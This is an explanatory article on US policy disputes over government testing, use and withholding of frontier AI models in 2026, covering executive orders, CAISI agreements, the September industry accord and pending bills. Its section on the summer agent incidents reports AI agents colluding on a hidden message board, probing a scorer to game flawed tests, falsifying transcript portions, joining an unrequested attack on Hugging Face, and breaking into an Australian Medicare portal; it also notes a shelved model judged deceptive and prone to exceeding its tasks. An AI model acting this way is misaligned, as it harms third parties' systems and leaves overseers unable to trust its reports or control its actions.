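# Government access to advanced AI in the United States: pending laws, lawsuits and policy disputes

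## What government access means and why it is in dispute

Government access to advanced AI is the ability of public authorities to test the most capable AI models, use them for their own work, or decide who else may have them. In the United States, private companies build and own these models, and no federal statute specifies when the government may examine one, use it or hold it back. This gap became a pressing political issue in 2026. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is strikingly good at finding weaknesses in software. Over the summer, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) at OpenAI broke into outside computer systems without being asked to. Officials, developers and legislators have argued since then over who should examine such models, how early, and under what authority. As of early December 2026, Congress has not settled the matter.

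These systems are usually called frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A model on the frontier this year may be well behind it the next, so each law or bill that relies on the idea has to set its own threshold. Executive Order 14409, which President Donald Trump signed in June 2026, defines a "covered frontier model" as one whose cyber capability, or skill in hacking, passes a classified threshold.

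### Testing, using and withholding a model

Access for testing lets officials find out what a model can do. On 5 May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before public release. CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently give the testers versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Testers who get only refusals learn little about what the model could do if someone bypassed its safeguards. With this kind of access, the developer still decides how to respond to what the government finds.

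Access for use makes the government a customer. On 5 June 2026 Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which directs the defence and intelligence agencies to "make the most advanced frontier models broadly available to national security professionals", as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The dispute over this kind of access is about terms, especially whether a supplier may prohibit particular uses. Anthropic prohibited surveillance and autonomous warfare, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

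A week later, on 12 June, the government used the third power, a say in who else may have a model. It ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the country, from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including the company's own foreign staff. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said that the only way to be sure of complying was to switch both models off for all customers. The government's letter did not detail the security concern. Anthropic understood it to be a "jailbreak", a method of getting round Fable's safeguards, and considered the example it had seen minor. Officials first restored Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, then lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

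A developer can welcome one of these powers and resist another. Anthropic worked with the government to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, refused to allow certain uses by the Pentagon, and obeyed the June directive while disputing the grounds for it. In the same statement, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, as long as a statute set out a fair and transparent process. So people who say they are for or against "government access" may mean quite different things.

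The timing of access matters as much as the kind. A pre-deployment evaluation tests a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before it goes into use, which in practice has mostly meant before its release to customers. But developers first use their models inside the company to write code, do research or take part in further tests. This internal deployment may continue after release. Under Trump's order, government access can begin up to 30 days before a developer plans to release a model to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. A model in internal use can reach the outside world well before then.

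### Orders, statutes, contracts and pledges

An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. It binds agencies, but it applies to a company only where a statute already gives an agency power over that company. The president enforces it by directing the officials concerned, and the next president can revoke it in a day. Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), includes the customary clause that it creates no right enforceable by any party against the United States, so a developer who thought that officials had misjudged its model could not sue on the strength of the order alone. The order also expressly provides that its sections on frontier models do not authorize mandatory licensing, meaning a rule that developers must get government approval before releasing a model.

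A statute binds both companies and agencies, and courts enforce it until Congress changes it or a court strikes it down. Many statutes also give an agency powers that it can later use for purposes few people had in mind, and the June directive seems to be an example. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis. Under that act, the Commerce Department may privately inform a company by letter that it needs an export licence for a particular activity. Commerce had sent such letters fairly regularly for semiconductors and chipmaking equipment bound for China, but using one to bar all foreign nationals from a commercial AI model was unprecedented. The legal basis remains an inference because the government did not publish the letter.

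A contract binds the parties who sign it, and either party can go to court over a breach. A company selling to the Pentagon therefore has terms that it negotiated and can try to hold the government to, which an executive order does not give it. The public and other developers ordinarily have no standing to enforce those terms and may never see them.

A pledge is a public promise, and it is weaker still. Signatories usually keep it to protect their reputation and to stay on good terms with whoever received it. The September accord, which the president and six companies signed on 29 September 2026, is a joint pledge. Pledges can still change what companies do, and they take weeks to arrange, while a statute may take years. But they are less reliable once a signatory finds them inconvenient.

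### The agencies involved

The Commerce Department has two roles that are in tension. It houses the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which includes CAISI, and it administers export controls on "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military applications. *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that a US official confirmed the June letter to Anthropic came from Commerce. So the department that invites developers to bring in unreleased models for testing can also stop them from supplying a model.

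CAISI works through agreements with AI developers. The Secretary of Commerce has made it industry's main point of contact in the government for testing commercial AI systems. It measures what models can do, works with developers on security research, and convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of specialists from across the government who give feedback on the evaluations. Some testing can take place in classified settings.

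The National Security Agency (NSA) is the Defense Department's signals intelligence agency. Under Order 14409, its director decides which models count as covered frontier models. The benchmark is classified, so outsiders cannot check what the threshold is. The Office of the National Cyber Director is a White House office that coordinates cyber policy across agencies. Its head advises the NSA director on that decision and helps design the voluntary arrangement under which developers give the government early access.

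### From the 2023 order to June 2026

Federal policy on frontier models effectively begins with Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Among many other things, the order required developers of the largest models to report the results of their safety tests to the government, under the authority of the Defense Production Act of 1950.

MeriTalk reports that Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first testing agreements in August 2024 with the body that is now CAISI. The companies promised access to major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service points out that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing or include every frontier developer.

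Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. The testing agreements remained in place because they were voluntary. CAISI later renegotiated them to suit the new administration's priorities, and in May 2026 it added the three further developers. Over the same period, the emphasis moved from AI safety, meaning keeping a model's behaviour in line with human values, towards security against cyberattacks and other outside threats.

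Claude Mythos Preview then made the hands-off policy harder to maintain. Anthropic judged the model too dangerous for general release and limited it to a small group of partners, including large technology companies and banks. *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (O'Brien, 2026) describes an urgent meeting at which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the outgoing Federal Reserve chair, Jerome Powell, warned the heads of Wall Street firms about the model. By 2 June Anthropic had admitted another 150 organizations. A private company was choosing which institutions would be first to use the model to find their own weak points, and the government had no settled procedure for taking part in that choice.

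The White House drafted an order and planned an Oval Office signing for 21 May, with technology executives present. Trump cancelled it. He disliked what he had seen in the text, and told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted nothing to "get in the way of that lead". On 2 June he signed Executive Order 14409 without a ceremony. It was unclear at the time how far it differed from the abandoned draft. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) treated the order as a fundamental change of direction. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, welcomed it but complained that the administration was now redoing something it had "hastily dismantled in its first year". His complaint is only partly fair, because the new scheme is voluntary and has a much narrower focus than Biden's order.

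### The agent incidents of 2026

Two incidents that summer changed what all sides had to argue about. In both, OpenAI agents working inside the company went beyond what their operators had asked for.

The larger one took place in July, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skill of tens of thousands of agents that it had meant to keep isolated from one another. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which the evaluation organization METR published on 26 August. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. Roughly 700 of them later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Many had been given tasks that a flaw in the test made impossible, and they were looking for a way to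 get a passing score anyway. Agents joined the attack despite recognizing that it was outside their assigned tasks.

OpenAI first said that the agents were trying to steal the test solutions, according to The Decoder. METR's revised explanation is that they seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, one of the investigators, adds in his *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents only rarely seemed intent on deceiving people. He estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity. The main model involved was an internal one.

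These findings rest on good but limited access. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts were so numerous and long that the investigators left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The agents under study had also falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts. METR took no payment but accepted free computing credits, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. The inquiry did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how deeply Hugging Face was compromised, or whether OpenAI's remedies were adequate. It also left out a related compromise of OpenAI's own systems, which continued after 13 July. California has since sued OpenAI over the attack.

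The other incident was smaller and came to light much more slowly. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from documents that a minister presented to the Australian parliament in November. On 19 June, an internal agent without the usual public safeguards was researching medical spending. After failing to obtain non-public data from one Australian agency, it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. (Some early reports give the date as 18 July.) OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs. On 10 September, the company emailed a report to an inbox for public tip-offs. Staff at the agency noticed the message the next day, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

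OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, personal information or credentials. The government also said that no personal information was involved. In AsiaOne's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles says the data was "not particularly sensitive" and the breach was the first known case of an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to Australian government systems. The number of systems involved was less clear. Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (2026) reported that three others might have been compromised, though nobody had confirmed this at the time. Four days later, in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologized for unauthorized access to Australian government "websites", in the plural.

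The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet reviewed the episode in its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*. The review focuses less on the immediate damage than on how poorly prepared the government was, and criticizes OpenAI's disclosure as late and poorly handled. It recommends, among other things, that Australia consider requiring AI safety incidents to be reported within a fixed time. The Australian government backed all 18 recommendations in November, according to *Australia Moves to Tighten AI Oversight After OpenAI Security Incident* (Ofonagoro, 2026).

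## The case for voluntary access

Australia's reviewers responded to the Medicare breach by suggesting a legal duty to report AI incidents, whereas the Trump administration responded to the summer's incidents by asking the companies for further promises. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that, in remarks on 29 September, Vice President JD Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

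Supporters of voluntary access generally accept that frontier models can be dangerous. They expect officials to see more of a model, and sooner, if the developer shares it willingly.

### Speed, cooperation and rules that age

Trump worried in May that a stricter order would make the United States lose its lead over China, and the order he signed in June starts from the same premise. Its first section, printed in the Federal Register, attributes that lead to the AI industry's talent and to a refusal to stifle it with "overly burdensome regulation". The White House's fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lists earlier steps in the same direction, including the repeal of Biden's AI policies, a plan in July 2025 to remove onerous rules, and an order in December 2025 aimed at reducing the cost of complying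 with differing state laws.

Speed matters for defence as well as commerce. A model that finds flaws in a hospital's software can help the hospital repair them if the hospital gets the model before an attacker gets one as good. If Chinese developers are only months behind, a long official review uses up much of the time in which American defenders have the better tool.

This is a good argument for short reviews, but less clearly one for voluntary reviews, since a compulsory 30-day test takes as long as a voluntary one. Supporters can reply that compulsory reviews tend not to stay short. Officials who can refuse approval will take the blame for a dangerous release, but few people will blame them for delaying a useful model, so they have a strong reason to ask for more time. Under a voluntary scheme, the review ends on the company's release date, whether or not the officials have finished.

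The second argument is that testers need the developer's help to find out what a new model can do. The developer has to supply a version with weakened safeguards, explain which tools the model works best with, and help interpret odd results. The Congressional Research Service expects companies that take part to face more probing questions about a model's architecture, its training data and the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). A law can force a company to hand over a model, but it is much harder to write one that makes engineers mention strange behavior they have noticed.

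Trump made a rougher version of this point after meeting the companies' leaders. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* quotes him telling reporters that the models are "very complex" and very hard for an outsider to get into. He also praised the developers' "tremendous self-policing".

But goodwill does not help when a company declines to take part. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if major developers stay out, and says the review may miss dangers if the criteria are too narrow or the time is too short. A legal duty can also coexist with a cooperative relationship. The need for developers' help is a reason to design a duty carefully, and supporters of voluntary access have to show that even a carefully designed duty would damage the relationship.

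The pace of the technology is another reason not to fix a threshold in statute. Biden's 2023 order singled out the largest models, but size becomes a poor guide when smaller models can do what only large ones could do before. If a statute relied on the wrong measure, Congress would have to amend it. House Speaker Mike Johnson made a similar point when he told reporters, according to Duball, that technological advances had "rendered obsolete" the principles and legislative solutions in an earlier report by the House task force on AI. The June order avoids the problem by letting officials set the threshold and revise it as models improve.

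However, a statute could delegate the same job to an agency, so the argument is stronger against detailed legislation than against legislation in general. Johnson's second reason was that consensus had proved "elusive". That political obstacle would remain even if the technology stopped changing.

Finally, supporters still propose to punish misuse. Section 4 of the June order directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under existing laws on computer crime, identity fraud and wire fraud. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors. Prosecution works best when a person meant to commit a crime. It is rather poorly suited to the July attack on Hugging Face, because the AI agents joined it without anyone at OpenAI asking them to.

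### How section 3 of the June order works

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 sets out how to put the preference for cooperation into practice. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian federal networks, 60 days to build the scheme. The deadline was 1 August 2026.

The agencies first had to develop a classified benchmarking process, meaning a standard way of measuring how good a model is at hacking, and set a threshold on that measure. If the benchmark were published, attackers would learn which abilities worry the government most, and developers could train a model to score just under the threshold. But secrecy means a developer may have to guess how close its model is to the threshold. The order partly addresses this by allowing officials to share their assessments with developers "as appropriate".

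The director of the NSA then decides which models pass the threshold, after consulting the president's science and technology adviser, the head of CISA and other officials. The threshold is based only on cyber capability, so a model that could help someone design a pathogen, or that often deceived its users, would not be a covered frontier model if its hacking ability were mediocre.

The remaining steps are voluntary. Developers can ask the government whether a model meets the definition, even while it is still under development. They can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. The order makes this access subject to protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, and against "insider risk", the danger that someone with authorized access will steal or leak the model. These protections matter to the argument for cooperation because a developer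 that fears for its trade secrets has good reason not to take part.

Press reports have often misdescribed the 30 days. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) calls them "pre-publication access", and heise's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* describes a month in which only the government has a model that would otherwise go straight to market. In the order, the period comes before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners", who get a model early to strengthen their defences. The word "other" implies that the government is itself a trusted partner, the first to get access. Public release comes later, and the order sets no interval before it. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that offers a week is within the terms.

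Under the order, the government and the developer choose the trusted partners together. The administration adopted this approach because Anthropic alone had chosen the first users of Mythos Preview that spring. The order has no rule for settling disagreements over the choice.

Section 3 ends by saying it does not authorize any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for the development, publication, release or distribution of AI models. This is the clause industry most wanted, but it only stops officials from using section 3 as the source of a licensing power. Section 5 expressly preserves the powers they hold under other laws. The June directive against Anthropic, which apparently rested on export-control law, came ten days after Trump signed the order.

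The agencies completed the framework in August but did not publish it. In the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of advocates asked Trump to release it.

### The vulnerability clearinghouse

Early access does little for security if nobody repairs the flaws a model finds. Section 2(d) of the order addresses this with an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, a central point for handling software flaws. The Treasury had to form it within 30 days, by 2 July, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. AI companies and critical infrastructure operators can choose whether to join.

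The clearinghouse coordinates scanning for software flaws so that a bank, an AI company and a federal agency do not all search the same program at once. It also looks for flaws itself, confirms that reported flaws are real, helps decide which to repair first, and coordinates the distribution of patches. The order of repairs matters because a capable model may find flaws faster than the people who maintain the software can fix them.

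The voluntary design makes sense for this task because a company that reports an unrepaired flaw reveals how someone could attack it, and it will do so more readily if it trusts the recipient. But the Congressional Research Service points to two problems. Gathering sensitive details of models and threats in federal systems creates a target for attackers. It was also unclear in July who would pay for the clearinghouse, since the order relies on existing funds and the Treasury did not specifically request money for it for the 2027 fiscal year.

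### An invented model on the order's calendar

Suppose an American company, Larkfield, builds Heron, a model that is very good at hacking. Larkfield takes part in the voluntary framework and plans to release Heron to trusted partners on 31 March 2027. The last column gives the limits of Executive Order 14409 taken alone.

| Date in 2027 | What Larkfield does | What the government can do | What the order does not let it do |
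|---|---|---|---|
| 11 January | Finishes training Heron and puts it to work inside the company | Ask about Heron, if it knows that the model exists | Demand notice, a copy, or a halt to internal use |
| 1 February | Asks whether Heron is a covered frontier model | Run the classified benchmark on the version that Larkfield supplies | Make Larkfield ask, or dictate the version |
| 15 February | Learns that the NSA director has designated Heron | Share as much of its assessment as it thinks appropriate | Attach any duty to the designation |
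| 1 March | Opens Heron to government testers | Test for up to 30 days, within the agreed protections | Insist on the full 30 days, or on any access |
| 15 March | Hears that Heron can break into software used by water utilities | Ask for a fix or a delay, and work on a patch through the clearinghouse | Order the fix or the delay |
| 24 March | Settles the list of trusted partners with officials | Propose a rural hospital or a community bank | Impose a partner on Larkfield |
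| 31 March | Releases Heron to the partners | Continue testing or using Heron if Larkfield agrees | Extend its own access |
| 12 May | Releases Heron to the public | Use Heron on the terms Larkfield offers, and prosecute people who commit crimes with it | Require approval before the release |

Larkfield runs Heron internally for 49 days before the testing period opens. An accident like those at OpenAI could happen in that time, and the order gives the government no right to know about the model. The order lets developers consult officials about models under development, so Larkfield could bring them in earlier, but it doesn't have to.

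The order counts the 30 days back from the partner release, so the government sees Heron a month before the partners but gets no say over the public release date in May. People often misread the period as running before the public release, which would mean the government first saw Heron on 12 April, nearly two weeks after the partners. If Larkfield skipped the partner stage and released Heron straight to the public, there would be no partner release to count back from.

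The 15 March entry is the hardest for supporters of voluntary access. Testers have found a serious problem but can only ask Larkfield to act on it. Supporters would expect the company to listen, because lawsuits and bad press would ruin it if it ignored the warning and its model then shut down a water supply. That is probably true of a large developer with a reputation to protect, but less obviously true of one that is short of money or racing a competitor, and nobody can tell in advance which kind will build the dangerous model. The government might also turn to another statute, as it did in June, but it would then be relying on compulsion rather than voluntary access.

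### From 90 days to 30

The order that Trump refused to sign on 21 May would have allowed up to 90 days of access. For Heron, a full 90 days before the partner release on 31 March would have begun on 31 December, when the model was still in training. Larkfield could have shown officials an unfinished model, shortened their access, or postponed the release until 11 April. Some industry officials had pressed for 14 days, in which case the testers would have received Heron on 17 March.

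The lobbying firm BGR compared the two texts and found only one other notable difference: the signed version adds the commerce secretary to the officials whom the agencies must consult. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, also describes the signed order as nearly identical to a draft that leaked on 22 May. So Trump's last-minute refusal, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, changed little besides the length of the testing period.

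BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vance, calls the result a "minor win" for the technology industry. The government still sets the standard for a covered model and helps choose the early users. Cooksey also notes a persistent fear that the voluntary system will later become mandatory. This complicates the argument from cooperation, because a company that expects its voluntary help to become a legal obligation has a reason to be careful about how much it offers.

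It is hard to judge how much the testers lost from the shorter period. Thirty days may be plenty of time to run a prepared set of hacking tests, but not much to discover something nobody thought to test for. The shorter period also makes participation less burdensome, which matters a lot because companies can leave the scheme.

### The September order and the September accord

Trump signed two documents on 29 September that are easily confused. One was an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or "SI", in their official communications. Mills (2026), in *Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence"*, gives its number as 14434. The order has little to do with access, except that it gave the president's science and technology adviser, Michael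 Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition. If Congress adopted one, it could help determine which systems a later law would cover.

The other document was the September accord, titled "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026) names the people who signed it alongside Trump: Elon Musk, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, Google's Sundar Pichai and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. Duball lists Musk's company as xAI, but later reports list it as SpaceX. Microsoft, which had agreed in May to let CAISI test its models, was not among the six companies.

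The accord contains four commitments:

- The companies will adopt technical controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended.
- They will give internal staff enough authority to stop models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
- They will have independent auditors check this.
- An independent committee of each company's board will review internal reports on progress.

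The second and third commitments seem to respond directly to the attack on Hugging Face. They also apply to a model's behaviour, which the June order does not cover, and an agent can misbehave long before its developer plans to release it. None of the four commitments gives the government access to a model. Employees, hired auditors and board members inspect the models instead. The accord therefore takes the preference for cooperation further than the order did, because officials step back from testing and rely on companies to organize their own supervision.

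Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", but it sets no consequences for a breach. Zuckerberg described it as "a start". webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reports that the text leaves room for Congress to write the commitments into law. Trump continued to oppose federal legislation, according to Duball.

Outside opinion was divided. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed a path towards self-regulation as "in many ways a positive step", but said it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, objected that the companies get to "define what counts as safety". This is a real weakness, because the accord lets each company state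 its own intentions for its models, and a promise that models will operate as intended is only as demanding as those intentions.

### The Super Intelligence Force and the December deadlines

Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force, to follow through on the accord. He announced it in early October, as CBS News reported in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it, and Emil Michael, Scott Kupor and Andrew Ferguson are vice chairs.

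*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes the SI Force's first official meeting, on 15 October. The force adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. It agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and dual-use applications; and "model control and accountability". Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the accord. Michael is to build a system for companies to warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The force did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting.

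That week the leaders of the SI Force also warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". The warning suggests that they do not see compliance as optional, even though the accord is voluntary. The SI Force has announced no penalties, and the accord gives it no way to punish a company that does not comply.

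The accord originally had no deadlines, but on 3 December the SI Force and the six companies agreed on some, according to a White House statement reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place. Each will also aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

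Faisal (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that the year-end commitments include roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity risks. The companies will now communicate with the SI Force through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, instead of separately. This is convenient for both sides, but it may make it harder for officials to notice when one company is lagging behind the other five.

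The accord has no penalties for a company that misses a deadline, and the White House said only that the companies "will aim" to carry out the measures. The SI Force can complain in private or name the company in public. Public embarrassment could work for some deadlines, because outsiders can see whether a company has announced a roadmap. They will find it much harder to tell whether internal standards exist, or whether a new monitoring team has the authority to stop anything.

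Even a company that meets every deadline will have completed little by February. The December deadline is for hiring the auditor, and nobody has set a date for finishing an audit. The parties also haven't defined the "critical areas" that the new controls are supposed to monitor, or agreed on when those controls must be fully working. It is also unclear how good the audits will be. Still, supporters can fairly point out that the companies went from signing a pledge to accepting dated commitments in nine weeks, and few bills move that fast.

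### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

The day before the accord, OpenAI provided the best evidence so far that a developer will restrain itself. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) reports that the company abandoned the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorized tasks.

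This decision put OpenAI at a disadvantage against several competitors, and no federal law required it. OpenAI's staff had run the tests, so they had the results first and could act on them without persuading an agency or waiting for a hearing. Anthropic had shown similar restraint in April, when it withheld Mythos Preview from general release. Together, the two cases are reasonable evidence that developers will sometimes hold back a model they could sell.

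The objection is that OpenAI alone wrote the standard, ran the tests and judged the result, and it could have reached a different decision. The June order would not have fixed this, because its benchmark measures hacking skill, and GPT-6.1 Astra's reported faults were deception and overreach. Cancelling a release also does not by itself stop a company from using a model internally, and OpenAI's agents caused trouble during internal use over the summer.

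However, Duball relays a New York Times report, published the day after OpenAI shelved the model, that the company had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before the attack on Hugging Face. Executives had called for faster testing of models, and the appropriate security checks did not take place. OpenAI therefore seems to have cut corners before the attack and applied a strict standard after it. Supporters of voluntary access can take this as a sign that developers learn from their mistakes, but it is also consistent with restraint that depends on how recently something went wrong.

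OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, November 2026). No federal law required the company to get approval for the release.

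## The case for mandatory evaluation and the bills that would require it

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra after deciding for itself that the model was ready. That decision may well have been right, but nobody outside the company had the power to overrule it. Supporters of mandatory evaluation think somebody should have that power. "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception," said Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

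By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three bills that would require evaluation by law and let the government stop a dangerous model. Jacobs drafted the SAFE AI Act with Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. Two more Democrats, Senator Adam Schiff of California and Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, lead the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act. The proposals differ considerably on who tests the models and what happens when a model fails.

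### Why supporters want a statute

A pledge binds only the companies that make it, and those are likely to be the ones that already take the danger seriously. Six companies signed the September accord, but a developer that thinks the risks are overblown, or that can't afford an auditor, can decline to. Just over two weeks before the accord, Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, endorsed placing independent monitors inside AI companies and added that legislation was "necessary to make this a requirement of all companies".

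Competition makes the problem worse. Suppose that Larkfield, the invented developer of the Heron model, and a rival both finish risky models in the same month that each need two months of repairs. If both companies make the repairs, neither loses customers to the other, but if only Larkfield does, its rival has the market to itself for two months. Each company therefore does better by releasing early, whatever the other does, although both might prefer that both had waited. A rule that binds them equally removes the disadvantage of being careful. OpenAI accepted that disadvantage when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but it can't be expected to do so every time.

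In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development deliberately. Signing a statement takes little effort, and a company may ask for a collective slowdown because it hopes to slow its rivals. Still, the request makes most sense if the signatories doubt that any one company can slow down alone.

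The government can sometimes stop a release without a new statute. In June it stopped two Anthropic models, apparently with a power that Congress had written for exports. But export controls are poorly suited to a model that is dangerous in the hands of Americans at home, or one that its developer uses only internally. A statute written for AI models could set out what officials have to find before they act, how long an order lasts, and who hears an appeal. In July LawAI, a legal research group, urged Congress to legislate as soon as possible so that the executive would not have to keep improvising. Anthropic also wanted a statutory process.

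A purpose-built statute could also apply earlier in a model's life. Nicholas Garcia of the consumer group Public Knowledge wrote that "the frontier needs real rules, not voluntary guardrails," in an analysis that Rep. Lori Trahan's office reproduced in *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"*. Garcia wanted binding rules during development, before deployment and after a model is in wide use. The June executive order offers the government access to a model only at the second of these stages.

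These arguments make a persuasive case for some legal duty, but they are much less useful for deciding how heavy it should be. A badly drafted statute could leave the government with less power than it has now. The history of the FRONTIER Act shows how much the drafting matters.

### From the Great American AI Act to H.R. 9925

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on an AI bill that would override state laws. According to LawAI, he persuaded Trahan, who wrote that the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos had led her to support the effort.

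Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June 2026, two days after Trump signed Order 14409. Four other members, two from each party, joined the release. The act was a discussion draft, which sponsors circulate for comment before they introduce a bill (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The 269-page text would have displaced state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws*, 2026). It set rules for frontier models and also covered workforce development, AI literacy, cybersecurity and international standards (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*).

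The House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, a group of House Democrats, rejected it the same day. In *House AI Commission on AI Discussion Draft* (2026), the commission said that the text did "not meet the enormity of the moment" and that many of the organizations it had consulted did not think the text could even serve as a starting point for talks.

Obernolte and Trahan then introduced the part on frontier models separately as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says this took seven weeks, which is fast for Congress on any subject. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House referred the bill on 23 July to its Energy and Commerce Committee, and to a second committee for the parts in that committee's jurisdiction. The four members who had joined the June draft cosponsored the bill.

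The narrower bill won over some of the draft's critics. In statements that Capitol Releases collected, Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes the auditing of AI companies, called it the strongest AI safety proposal to date and singled out its auditing provisions and its more limited effect on state law. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, was less favorable, objecting that the bill still overrode state safeguards and gave whistleblowers no way to report a violation. The whistleblower complaint is serious because the summer's agent incidents took place inside a company, where employees were best placed to notice them.

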